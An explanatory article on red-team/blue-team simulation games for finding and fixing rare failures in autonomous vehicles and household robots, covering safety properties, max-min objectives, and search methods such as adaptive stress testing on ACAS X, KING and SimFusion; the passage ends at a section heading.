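# Red-team and blue-team games for finding and fixing rare failures in robots and autonomous vehicles

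## How the game works and what counts as a failure

A red-team/blue-team game is a way to test and repair the program that controls a robot or an autonomous vehicle. The red team searches a simulator for situations where the machine does harm. The blue team revises the program so that those situations end safely, and the red team searches again. A person, a conventional program or a trained model can play either part. The game targets failures that ordinary testing rarely finds, such as a car hitting a pedestrian who steps out at exactly the wrong moment, or a robot setting a cup slightly too close to the edge of a table just before somebody bumps into it.

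The *policy* is the program that turns what the machine senses into what it does. A car's policy takes in camera images and the car's speed and outputs steering and braking. Some machines also have a guard around the policy, such as a rule that limits speed near people, and *controller* means the policy and the guard together. The *simulator* computes how the machine and everything around it would move, a fraction of a second at a time, so a crash uses computing time but damages nothing. A *scenario* is one test situation, including the starting scene and everything that other people, vehicles and objects do in it. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van two seconds after the car turns into the street is one scenario, and the same pedestrian stepping out half a second later is a different one. A *round* is one search by the red team and one revision by the blue team.

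The names come from American war games of the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes a programme that the US Navy set up in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in its own missile submarines before the Soviet Union did. The board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed that red against blue is "not a win or lose game", since the point is for blue to learn. In 2004 Upton, Johnson and McDonald, in *Breaking Blue*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the most successful candidates, to tune simulated attackers against the defenders of a fixed structure. They ran 80 candidates 50 times each in each of 25 generations, a total of 100,000 simulation runs, and never changed the defenders' settings. Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010), in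 *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, contrasted such one-sided searches, after which people had to improve the defences slowly by hand, with coevolution, in which an algorithm adapts the defenders as well. Coevolved defences coped with a wider range of attacks but performed only moderately well against them. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, applied the exercise to robots. A scripted chatbot on the red side put questions to ChatGPT and a human partner on the blue side, who filled gaps in a robot's model of places such as a lunar habitat or a household.

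### Failures, and why random testing misses them

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a *failure* as any violation of a *safety property*, a statement that a particular bad event never happens. For two aircraft, the property might be that they never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. Flying 400 feet apart horizontally is then not a failure if the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically.

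The red team chooses a sequence of disturbances x, such as the turns and climbs of the other aircraft. The simulator f converts x into a sequence of states s = f(x), where each state describes the whole scene at one instant. If s violates the property, x is a failure. The machine and the simulator stay fixed during the search, so the red team can change only x.

This definition applies to the machine and its surroundings together, over time. Nobody can check "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" by inspecting the car alone. Including the surroundings also makes the search space enormous. A pedestrian with five possible movements at each of twenty moments has about 95 trillion possible sequences of movements. Safety properties still suit red-teaming, which produces concrete counterexamples, because a single simulated crash refutes the claim that the car never crashes. No finite recording could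 refute the claim that the car will eventually arrive.

Engineers build a policy for *nominal conditions*, the ordinary scenarios in which it normally succeeds. The *deployment distribution* describes how often each scenario would occur in real use, and a rare failure is one whose scenarios make up a very small share of that distribution. Suppose that share is one in 100,000. A tester who draws 10,000 scenarios at random from the deployment distribution will see no failure with probability (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The chance of seeing no failure is still 37% with 100,000 runs, and drops to 5% with about 300,000. Testing without seeing a failure does put a statistical upper bound on the failure rate, but a loose one. In deployment, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each meet 100 scenarios a day would produce the failure about once a day.

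Fatal road accidents are so rare that random testing is impractical. The US rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death in about 98 million miles (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) estimates that evaluating an autonomous vehicle's safety in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles.

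The *curse of rarity*, as Liu and Feng call the problem, affects learning as well as testing. A neural network learns through small corrections to its parameters, each an average of the corrections computed from a batch of examples. If only the safety-critical examples provide useful corrections, the ordinary ones add only noise to the average. Liu and Feng define the rarity r of critical events as −log₁₀ of their probability, so a probability of one in 100,000 gives r = 5. They prove that the usual average has the same expected value as one that sets the contribution of every non-critical example to zero, but at least 10ʳ times the variance. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, at r = 5 the usual method would need at least 100,000 times as many examples to produce an equally steady correction.

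The proof assumes that the pushes from ordinary examples cancel exactly, and that the size of a push does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about size to hold approximately, particularly early in training, so the exact factor deserves less weight than the trend, which is that every improvement to a policy makes its remaining failures rarer and so leaves less to learn from.

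A red team searches for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to happen. The failures it finds therefore don't follow the deployment distribution, so fifty crashes from an adversarial search are not enough on their own to estimate how often the car would crash in use. The basic game requires only the ability to find failures. Corso and colleagues explain that picking the most likely failure or estimating an overall failure rate also requires a model of how probable each disturbance is.

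### The objective

Two recent papers on driving write the game as a single formula. One is *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces a training method named ADV-0; the other is by Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*. With π for the controller and φ for the scenario, the formula reads:

max over π ∈ Π of [ min over φ ∈ Φ of J(π, φ) ], where J(π, φ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

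J is the expected total score of controller π in scenario φ. At each moment t, the scene is in state sₜ and the controller takes action aₜ. The reward R scores that moment, adding points for progress along the route and subtracting many for a collision or a departure from the road. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less. The sum Σ runs over all moments up to a time limit, and E averages over any remaining randomness in the simulator and the controller.

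Π is the set of controllers the blue team could build, and Φ is the set of scenarios open to the red team, which should contain only physically plausible ones. The inner minimum is the red team's move: given a controller, find the scenario in which it scores lowest. The outer maximum is the blue team's: choose the controller whose lowest score is highest. The order matters, because the red team replies to a controller it can already test. (In both papers the red team is a trained model that generates traffic, so the minimum formally runs over that model's parameters instead of over single scenarios.)

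In an invented example of how the formula ranks controllers, three cars approach a crossing where, once in 100,000 times, a parked van hides a child about to run into the road.

| Controller | Score at an ordinary crossing | Score with the hidden child | Average over the deployment distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1,000 | 9.99 | −1,000 |
| Cautious | 8 | 5 | 8.00 | 5 |
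| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast car scores much higher on average, because its disaster counts for only one crossing in 100,000. The max-min formula ignores how often each scenario occurs, and under it the cautious car scores higher. The cautious car also beats the car that never moves, since the reward includes progress. It still may not be the better product, because the formula gives a one-in-a-billion scenario the same weight as a daily one, and the cautious car drives more slowly at the other 99,999 crossings.

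If Φ also includes a scenario in which a truck rams the car from behind whatever the car does, all three controllers score −1,000 there. Their worst cases are then equal, so the formula can't distinguish between them. Mei and colleagues describe the same problem in training. When a collision is unavoidable, the policy receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it gets no useful signal about how to avoid accidents and starts driving too conservatively. They therefore restrict the red team to *solvable* scenarios, meaning those that at least one possible controller could get through safely.

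The formula also makes the game zero-sum, so the red team loses whatever the blue team gains. Many earlier systems were not zero-sum because they scored the red team on collisions alone, while the blue team's reward also covered efficiency and comfort. According to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, this kind of red team overlooks failures like a car running off the road, and the blue team learns to avoid particular collisions while other weaknesses persist. ADV-0 instead gives the red team the exact negative of the blue team's score. It counts a scenario as critical if the policy's total score is at or below a chosen threshold, so a failure can be anything that loses the policy enough points. This definition is broader than the violation of one safety property, but it is also vaguer because it depends on the weights in the reward.

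The formula usually cannot be solved directly. Physics simulators generally do not supply the derivatives that direct optimisation needs, and even with them, it is difficult to trace the effect of an early action through a long simulation. Instead, the teams take turns. The red team searches for the worst scenario for a fixed controller, and the blue team then trains the controller against what the red team found. The quality of this approximation depends on the search, because the worst scenario the red team finds may not be the worst possible.

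### A home robot and a fragile vase

A collision is an obvious candidate for a failure on the road, but in a home, someone first has to work out what could go wrong and for whom. *Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a game for household robots that starts with this step.

In their notation, a state s is a snapshot of the room, the robot and the people in it. A *hazard function* h assigns 1 to every hazardous state and 0 to every other. A *safety rule* r assigns 1 to a state that satisfies the rule and 0 to a state that breaks it. A scenario is a finite sequence of states (s₁, …, sₙ) linked by possible transitions, so it includes the robot's own movements. It is hazardous if h(sᵢ) = 1 for at least one state, and it violates the rule if r(sᵢ) = 0 for at least one.

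The two functions can give different results. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot in a kindergarten that must place every object at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. Suppose that h marks only the moment when something falls. A can 2 cm from the edge breaks the rule, but there is no hazard if nobody bumps the table. A can 12 cm from the edge satisfies the rule, but a child who tugs at the tablecloth may still bring the can down. The tablecloth case is the more valuable find for a red team because it shows that harm can occur while every state satisfies the rule, so the rule itself is incomplete.

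Both functions evaluate one state at a time and return only yes or no. The properties in Corso and colleagues' survey apply to the whole sequence, so they can express time limits and the order of events. h can do that only if each state includes a record of the past. A yes-or-no result also doesn't show the red team whether it is getting closer to a failure. A can that stops a millimetre short of falling gets the same result as one in the middle of the table. Search methods usually need a graded measure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles.

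To decide which hazards to simulate, Dorofeev and colleagues work forward from the things that need protection, which they call *assets*. A mapping E takes each asset a to a set E(a) of *exposure modes*, the ways in which that asset could come to harm. A second mapping G takes each exposure mode e to a set G(e) of hazardous scenarios, each with a concrete chain of causes. Odinokov and Yavorskiy give examples at each stage:

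| Asset | Exposure mode | Hazard scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A child | Falling object | The robot sets a can 2 cm from the edge, a child runs past and bumps the table, and the can falls |
| A person's arm | Moving actuator | Something blocks a sensor, and the robot fails to detect the person |
| Stored goods | Dropping | The robot's gripper has the wrong torque setting |
| Battery pack | Overheating | The cooling control loop malfunctions |

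For each scenario, engineers would then build a simulated scene, inject the fault and generate thousands of variations in lighting, viewpoint and human pose. The functions h and r label the results automatically, and the labelled data go into training.

This chain depends on a complete list of assets. An asset missing from the list has no exposure modes or scenarios, so damage to it never counts as a failure. Odinokov and Yavorskiy ask for an exhaustive, unfiltered list, down to a bystander's eyesight and the quality of the soil. Some harms are also hard to analyze this way because no single fault causes them. Odinokov and Yavorskiy give the example of a warehouse in which every robot behaves correctly but the robots together deadlock.

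Even a perfect list leaves far too many scenarios to simulate. Twenty objects with ten possible positions each give 10²⁰ arrangements, before counting any movement by the robot or people. Most of those arrangements are harmless, and simulating them would reveal nothing useful. Dorofeev and colleagues therefore use the game to choose which scenarios are worth simulating.

The game takes place in a digital twin, a simulated copy of one particular home. One suggested way to build it is with an ordinary device such as a smartphone camera. A register lists the objects in the home and their weaknesses. It combines general databases with the household's own instructions, such as a note that the blue vase is fragile. The red team can combine robot actions, placements of objects and movements of people in any order, as long as the result is physically possible and adds no new objects. The blue team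 starts with general and household rules. After each round it may add a restriction, adjust a parameter or prohibit a particular arrangement of things.

In the driving games, the policy drives the car and the red team controls only the traffic. In this game, the red team also chooses the robot's actions. The policy amounts to a list of prohibitions, and the red team, as the authors describe it, may have the robot do anything the list doesn't prohibit. A hazard found this way shows that the rules permit a harmful action, but not whether the robot would ever choose it.

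In the first round, for example, the red team has the gripper come down on the blue vase from above, which breaks the simulated vase and scores a point. The blue team examines the attack and adds a rule that prohibits approaching the vase from above. In the second round, the red team must find a hazard that the new rule does not cover. The original example does not specify this attack, but the gripper could approach from the side and push the vase off its shelf, or the robot could hit the vase with its elbow while reaching for a book. The blue team might respond to the elbow attack by requiring a minimum distance between the vase and every part of the arm, which would cover many attacks instead of the single one covered by the first rule.

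A blue team could also forbid the robot to go near the vase, or to move at all, and the proposed game has no penalty for this. The driving objective penalizes lost progress through R, but the home game awards points only for hazards, and a robot that does nothing would cause few of them. Anyone who builds the game will need to add a measure of whether the robot still does its chores.

After every attempt, successful or not, the simulator logs the initial scene, the version of the policy in force, the outcome (safe or hazardous), and the sequence of actions by the robot, the people and the environment. Without the policy version, the outcome label would be ambiguous, because a scenario that breaks the vase under the first set of rules may be impossible under the second. The log serves as training data, and engineers can also use it to trace each rule back to the attack that prompted it when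 checking whether the rule is still needed.

Play stops after a set number of rounds, at a time limit, or when the red team can find no new hazards. The last condition is less reassuring than it sounds, because a weak search can miss hazards that remain.

### The can on the table

Dorofeev and colleagues have not run this game. They describe their paper as ongoing work that formulates the problem and proposes a design, and its one experiment is narrower. They used the robot simulator Webots to make videos of a can on a table, either at a safe distance from the edge or too close to it, from several viewpoints and under different lighting. They then trained a classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe placements, using frames from five of these videos, in which unsafe placements were the minority.

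Judged frame by frame, the classifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.69, meaning that about 1% of its "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms and it missed 31% of the truly unsafe frames. The authors welcome the high precision because false alarms erode an operator's trust, but the missed frames are more worrying when a child is in the room.

The result shows that a model trained on a small set of simulated images can sometimes recognise a simple hazard. The experiment had no red team, the researchers did not revise a policy or run a second round, and no robot acted on the classifier's outputs. Five videos also provide limited evidence, since neighbouring frames from the same video look nearly alike.

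The paper concludes from this experiment that the real bottleneck is discovering scenarios, and that learning is not the difficult part once someone has defined them. The results fit poorly with that conclusion, because this scenario was completely specified and the classifier still missed almost a third of the unsafe frames. The paper attributes the misses to a shortage of borderline placements in the training data, which a red team ought to supply. That may well be right. A modest experiment could check it by training one classifier on extra frames chosen at random and another on the same number of frames from a red team's search, then comparing their recall, but the paper reports no such comparison.

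## Searching a simulator for failures

An automatic red team usually does *black-box* testing, meaning it has no access to the controller's code or network weights. It proposes a scenario, runs it in the simulator and uses the outcome to choose the next one. Mathematical proof can rule out some failures in a small neural network, but Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it, so testers have to search for failures instead.

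### Turning a crash into a score

Red teams give each run a graded score because a yes-or-no result cannot guide a search. For collisions, the usual score is the *miss distance*, the smallest gap during the run between the machine and anything it might hit. If a car passes 3 metres from a pedestrian in one run and 40 centimetres away in another, the red team next tries a scenario similar to the second.

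Miss distance is no help with a rule such as "stay below the speed limit for the first 20 seconds". For rules like this engineers use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Every formula in it yields a number as well as a verdict. The number, called the *robustness*, is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if the run broke it, and its size is the margin. The calculation works upwards from the parts of the formula:

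| Part of the rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A, within a time window | the lowest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | the highest value of A in the window |

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through the speed rule for a simulated car. The red team sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, so a scenario is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 inside the 20-second window, and the robustness is about +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21, which means the car violates the rule.

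Robustness can also mislead a search because, as Corso and colleagues describe, quantities with large numerical values dominate the score. The earlier rule for keeping two aircraft apart has limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its robustness at any instant is the larger of two margins, the horizontal gap minus 500 and the vertical gap minus 100. If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,500 and −50, so the score is 2,500. Bringing both aircraft to the same height makes a collision easier to arrange but leaves the score unchanged. Rescaling the quantities helps, but it requires the range of each one, which testers may not have in advance. Taking the larger or smaller of several quantities also puts kinks in the score, which cause problems for any method that follows its slope.

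### Any failure, the likeliest failure or many failures

A red team can have three different aims. *Falsification* looks for any scenario x that breaks the rule. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the highest probability p(x) among those that break it. The third aim is a collection of failures that differ from one another. (Estimating how often the controller fails overall is a separate task, which needs separate methods.)

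Likelihood matters because almost any vehicle can be made to crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any controller to avoid it. A search that ignores likelihood may return thousands of such cases.

An invented example shows how the aims differ. A car must not touch anything at more than 5 km/h. In failure A, the car hits a van at 50 km/h after several other drivers each do something very unusual, and the scenario's log-likelihood (the natural logarithm of its probability) is −30. In failure B, the car scrapes a parked vehicle at 10 km/h after one driver brakes oddly, and the log-likelihood is −8. The robustness is 5 − 50 = −45 for A and 5 − 10 = −5 for B.

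| Aim | Selected failure |
|---|---|
| Any failure, stopping at the first | Whichever the search reaches first |
| Any failure, continuing to the lowest robustness | A, the severe one |
| Most likely failure | B, the milder one |
| Many different failures | Both, if the search counts them as different |

B is e²², or about 3.6 billion, times as likely as A, so a red team that drew failures in proportion to their likelihood would almost never draw A. Even a large collection of failures can therefore miss a severe one unless the search explicitly rewards finding different failures. Whether A deserves attention depends on its harm as well as its probability, and none of the three aims includes a way to weigh one against the other.

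The log-likelihoods come from a model of how other road users behave, and that model may be crude. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had no driving data to fit, so they assigned the probabilities by hand in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*. At each time step, a car behaves normally with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01 and speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. With these probabilities, a run of about 45 steps has a log-likelihood near −8 if it contains one sharp disturbance and near −30 if it contains roughly four. If real drivers brake sharply ten times as often as the model assumes, the ranking of failures can change.

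### Cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation

The *cross-entropy method* searches by repeatedly narrowing a probability distribution over scenarios. Suppose that a scenario has one parameter, the moment when a pedestrian steps out. The red team starts with a bell curve centred on 5 seconds and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 100 step-out times from the curve and simulate each one.
2. Keep the ten runs with the lowest scores.
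3. Fit a new bell curve to those ten times.
4. Draw the next 100 times from the new curve.

The method needs only a score from each run, and the 100 runs can go in parallel. It is wasteful when runs are slow, because 90 of the 100 results are not used to fit the next curve. It also tends to settle on a single failure. Suppose the car fails when the pedestrian steps out at about 2 seconds or about 8 seconds. If eight of the ten best runs are near 2, later curves shift towards 2 and narrow until the search almost never tries times near 8. If the ten runs split evenly, a single bell curve fitted to them peaks at 5 seconds, where the car is safe. A curve with several peaks can represent both failures but needs more samples to fit.

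*Bayesian optimisation* reduces the number of runs needed by using earlier results to choose each new scenario. After a few initial runs, it fits a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of any untested scenario and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The red team then simulates the scenario with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and κ is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours uncertain scenarios. With κ = 2, a scenario with a predicted miss distance of 2.0 ± 0.1 metres gets a value of 1.8. One with a prediction of 3.0 ± 1.5 metres gets 0.0, so the red team runs the second, even though its predicted miss distance is larger. The red team then updates the surrogate with the new result and repeats the process.

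Bayesian optimization suits a slow simulator and a scenario with a handful of parameters. The computation needed to fit the standard surrogate grows with the cube of the number of runs, and with hundreds of parameters the runs are too sparse to support useful predictions. A smooth surrogate also fits badly where a tiny change in timing turns a clear miss into a crash. Like the cross-entropy method, the basic version looks for one lowest point. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) instead uses it to look for several critical zones of one driving function, so the search has to keep exploring after it finds the first.

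### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

Both of these methods fix a whole scenario before the run begins. Adaptive stress testing, the approach of Lee and colleagues, chooses the disturbances one moment at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in total. For state s and disturbance x, the reward R(s, x) is:

- R_E, if the run has just ended in a failure
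- −d, if the run has just ended without one
- log p(x | s), at every earlier step

R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more, d is the miss distance, and p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a run that fails is R_E plus the run's log-likelihood. If R_E is large enough, the most likely failure therefore has the highest total. If R_E is 0, failure A from the example above scores −30, while a likely near miss with a log-likelihood of −3 and a miss distance of 5 scores −8, so the search would favor the near miss. If R_E is 100, A scores 70, B scores 92, and the near miss still scores −8. The reward doesn't depend on severity, so once the search has found a failure, it looks only for a more likely one.

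Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program whose internal memory was hidden, so the search could not save a moment of an encounter and return to it. The search instead chose the *seeds* that fix the output of the simulator's random-number generator, because replaying the same seeds reproduces the same encounter exactly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds also spares the red team from controlling the sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one.

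The search was a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the seeds it has tried. In each run it follows the branches with the best rewards so far, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited. At the end of the recorded branches, it adds a new one, finishes the run with random seeds and updates the reward estimates along the path. The search limits how fast the number of branches at each point can grow, because otherwise it would try a new seed on every visit and no branch would get enough visits for a reliable estimate.

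In the main test, two aircraft carrying the same prototype approached each other from starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. Pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for any later one. Sensors had no noise. The red team controlled how the pilots flew when no instruction applied, and their turns and airspeed throughout. The search ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations per encounter, it found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

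These figures don't measure collision risk, because the starting positions already favoured a conflict and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres. A more informative comparison is with ordinary random simulation, which found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

Several of the two-aircraft failures came from bad timing. One aircraft received an instruction to climb while above the other, but the two crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below. Other failures needed a pilot to manoeuvre aggressively towards the other aircraft just before passing it, which Lee and colleagues consider rarer in practice than in their model. Earlier warnings would prevent some of these collisions but also produce more unnecessary alerts. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting coordination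 messages and then instructions to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Another experiment ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the search for finding near collisions that occurred with one system but not the other. The search kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. It found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting positions. This result agrees with much larger random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. The 28 cases are arguably the more useful result for a blue team, because they show where ACAS X does worse than TCAS despite being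 safer overall.

When a search returned no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one. Tree search also becomes hard to manage in long scenarios. Other red teams train a neural network to choose disturbances. The network handles long scenarios better and can react to the controller's actions as they happen, but Corso and colleagues warn that training it can need many runs and can be brittle. The 2025 paper on Bayesian optimisation adds that a trained adversary has to be retrained whenever the vehicle or its driving function changes, which in a repeated game happens after every revision by the blue team.

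### Following the slope

The red team could lower the score much more easily if the simulator also computed how each steering movement by another car changes it. Physics simulators rarely supply these derivatives, so *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) replaces the driving simulator's detailed physics with the kinematic bicycle model, a simple formula for vehicle motion. The formula is differentiable, so the red team can compute the derivatives directly.

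KING starts with ordinary traffic and simulates 20 seconds in 80 steps. It computes a score to minimize, which has three parts: the average distance between the tested car and the nearest adversarial car, a penalty when adversarial cars come too close to each other, and a penalty when they approach the edge of the road. It works backwards from this score to slightly adjust every steering and acceleration command of the adversarial cars, then simulates again. It repeats this process until the tested car crashes or time runs out.

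An adversarial car's movement affects the cost directly, by changing that car's position, and indirectly, by changing what the tested car's sensors pick up and therefore how the tested car drives. KING computes the slope of the cost from the direct effect only. The tested car still reacts during each simulation, but KING leaves that reaction out when it corrects the adversarial car's movement. Each correction therefore takes less compute, and the method works even when the camera simulation or the driving policy is not differentiable.

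Hanselmann and colleagues compared search methods on 80 routes with one, two or four adversarial cars, giving each method 180 seconds of computing on one graphics processor per route:

| Method | Routes with a collision found | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary relative of the cross-entropy method | 68.3% | 1.40 |
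| Slopes along both paths | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| KING, direct path only | 82.5% | 1.90 |

In the time allowed, KING ran about 95 iterations per route, compared with 130 for random search, but still found more collisions. Bayesian optimisation did slightly worse than random search, probably because the search space was so large: four cars with two commands at each of 80 steps give 640 parameters. The 66.7% figure for random search is more surprising. The tested policy crashed easily, so random guesses often caused a collision. In ACAS X, where failures were far rarer, random simulation found none, which suggests that the advantage of a clever search over a random one grows as the blue team improves the controller.

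That improvement may also weaken KING. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the ignored path will matter more once a policy is hard to attack. Following a slope leads only to the nearest low point, and KING stops at its first collision, so the variety of its results depends on the variety of the starting traffic. KING produced six groups of collisions, including cut-ins, head-on crashes and crashes at junctions. In about 20% of the scenarios, a rule-based expert driver could not find a safe way through either.

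### Searching for different failures

Restarting from many scenes and discarding near-duplicates are the simplest remedies for a search that keeps returning the same crash. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer took a more systematic approach and tried to sample from the whole distribution of failures. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure, and let s′ be the state that follows disturbance x. The red team then draws its disturbances with probability

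π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

Suppose a nearby driver behaves normally with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01. The chance of a crash is 0.001 if the driver behaves normally and 0.5 if the driver accelerates. The overall chance of a crash is then v(s) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. The red team picks the acceleration with probability 0.005 / 0.00599, or about 0.83, instead of 0.01. If v is exact, every run ends in a failure, and the failures occur with the same relative frequencies as they would without the red team.

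Computing v is the hard part, because the method works backwards from crashes and needs a list of all possible states and a model of the disturbances. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer gave each car 900 states, so two cars have 810,000 joint states and five have about 590 trillion. For five cars, they computed v for each pair containing the tested car and trained a neural network to combine the results. Their method found more failures than random simulation or the cross-entropy method in both the two-car and five-car tests. But the samples still follow likelihood, so a failure like A in the earlier example would almost never appear.

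Another option is to search one aspect of the scenario at a time. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) first trains an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning and records the attacks that succeed. A genetic algorithm then replays those attacks from different starting positions, lanes and speeds, and the tested car responds anew each time.

One method counts distinct failures by converting each crash into a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and grouping crashes whose sequences differ by only a few edits. This reduced about 200 unique failures per controller to about 12 patterns. A blue team can read 12 patterns, and the count also shows when a red team has found the same mistake 200 times. However, the number of patterns depends on which events the vocabulary includes, and two crashes with different causes inside the controller fall into one group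 if the cars moved in the same way.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Humeniuk and colleagues gave every method a budget of 4,000 evaluations against two learned driving policies on a simulated two-lane highway, and repeated each test at least ten times. They counted only *valid* failures, in which the adversary had left the tested car a safe distance to react. A genetic algorithm found more of these than random actions did. It also beat an earlier reinforcement-learning adversary, partly because that adversary had been trained with a reward for every collision, valid or not. An adversary trained to cause valid collisions beat the genetic algorithm. The two-step combination, which trains the adversary and searches the starting conditions one after the other, found 60% to 70% more valid failures than that adversary alone. Doing both at the same time gave less stable results.

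The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools on a fixed set of simulated systems and rules. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that in the 2024 results, the tools found violations about equally often but differed widely in how many simulations they needed. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list results for 21 rules from the 2025 competition, with ten attempts per rule and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The best tool for each rule found a violation in all ten attempts, usually within a few dozen simulations. For 20 of the 21 rules, that tool was FReaK, which fits a simple linear surrogate and computes which scenario should come closest to a violation. Random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts for 12 rules and in none for six.

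Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues then gave the job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which received the written rule, the names of the inputs and the results of its last ten attempts. Although they capped it at 100 simulations, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 rules. On six rules it succeeded with the first simulation in every run. A purely numerical method could do that only by luck, but the first guess is easy when the rule limits speed and one input is named "throttle". On four other rules the model never succeeded. The comparison is equal in simulations, but the language model had more information than the numerical methods, and the public benchmark may have been in its training data.

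*DreamTest* (2026) tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning in three settings: parking, a simulated humanoid and a small racing car called DonkeyCar. Each method could propose 50 scenarios to run in the simulator. Random testing found fewer than one new failure on average in parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four with the humanoid. No search algorithm performed best in all three settings. On DonkeyCar, searches that started from known failures used many of their 50 scenarios to replay those failures.

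The choice of simulator can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of evaluating scenarios, all with the same genetic algorithm. One uses a simplified simulator without realistic sensors and physics, and another uses a detailed simulator that includes them. A third uses a surrogate model where its predictions look reliable and the detailed simulator elsewhere. The paper's own method, also called SimFusion, uses a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree on a scenario, and runs it in the simplified one only if they probably would. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, and the percentage of all known failure types that each method found.

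| Test and time limit | Cheap only | Detailed only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 17 (23%) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 (0%) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Highway lane change, 6 hours | 6 (22%) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

In the braking test, the surrogate search found twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but it found only 11% of the failure types, while the detailed simulator found 60%. A blue team working from the surrogate search's results would have learned about fewer weaknesses.

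SimFusion's time limits exclude the runs needed to train its classifier, which took 7.4 hours for one of the two driving systems. When Sorokin and colleagues spread that time over six searches, the time per failure rose from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the 99 seconds for the surrogate. SimFusion also missed some failures because they didn't occur in the less detailed simulator. When the researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in that simulator, 20% of those in the braking test and 16% of those in the lane-change test failed in the detailed one.

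## Scenarios written by people and by language, image and video models

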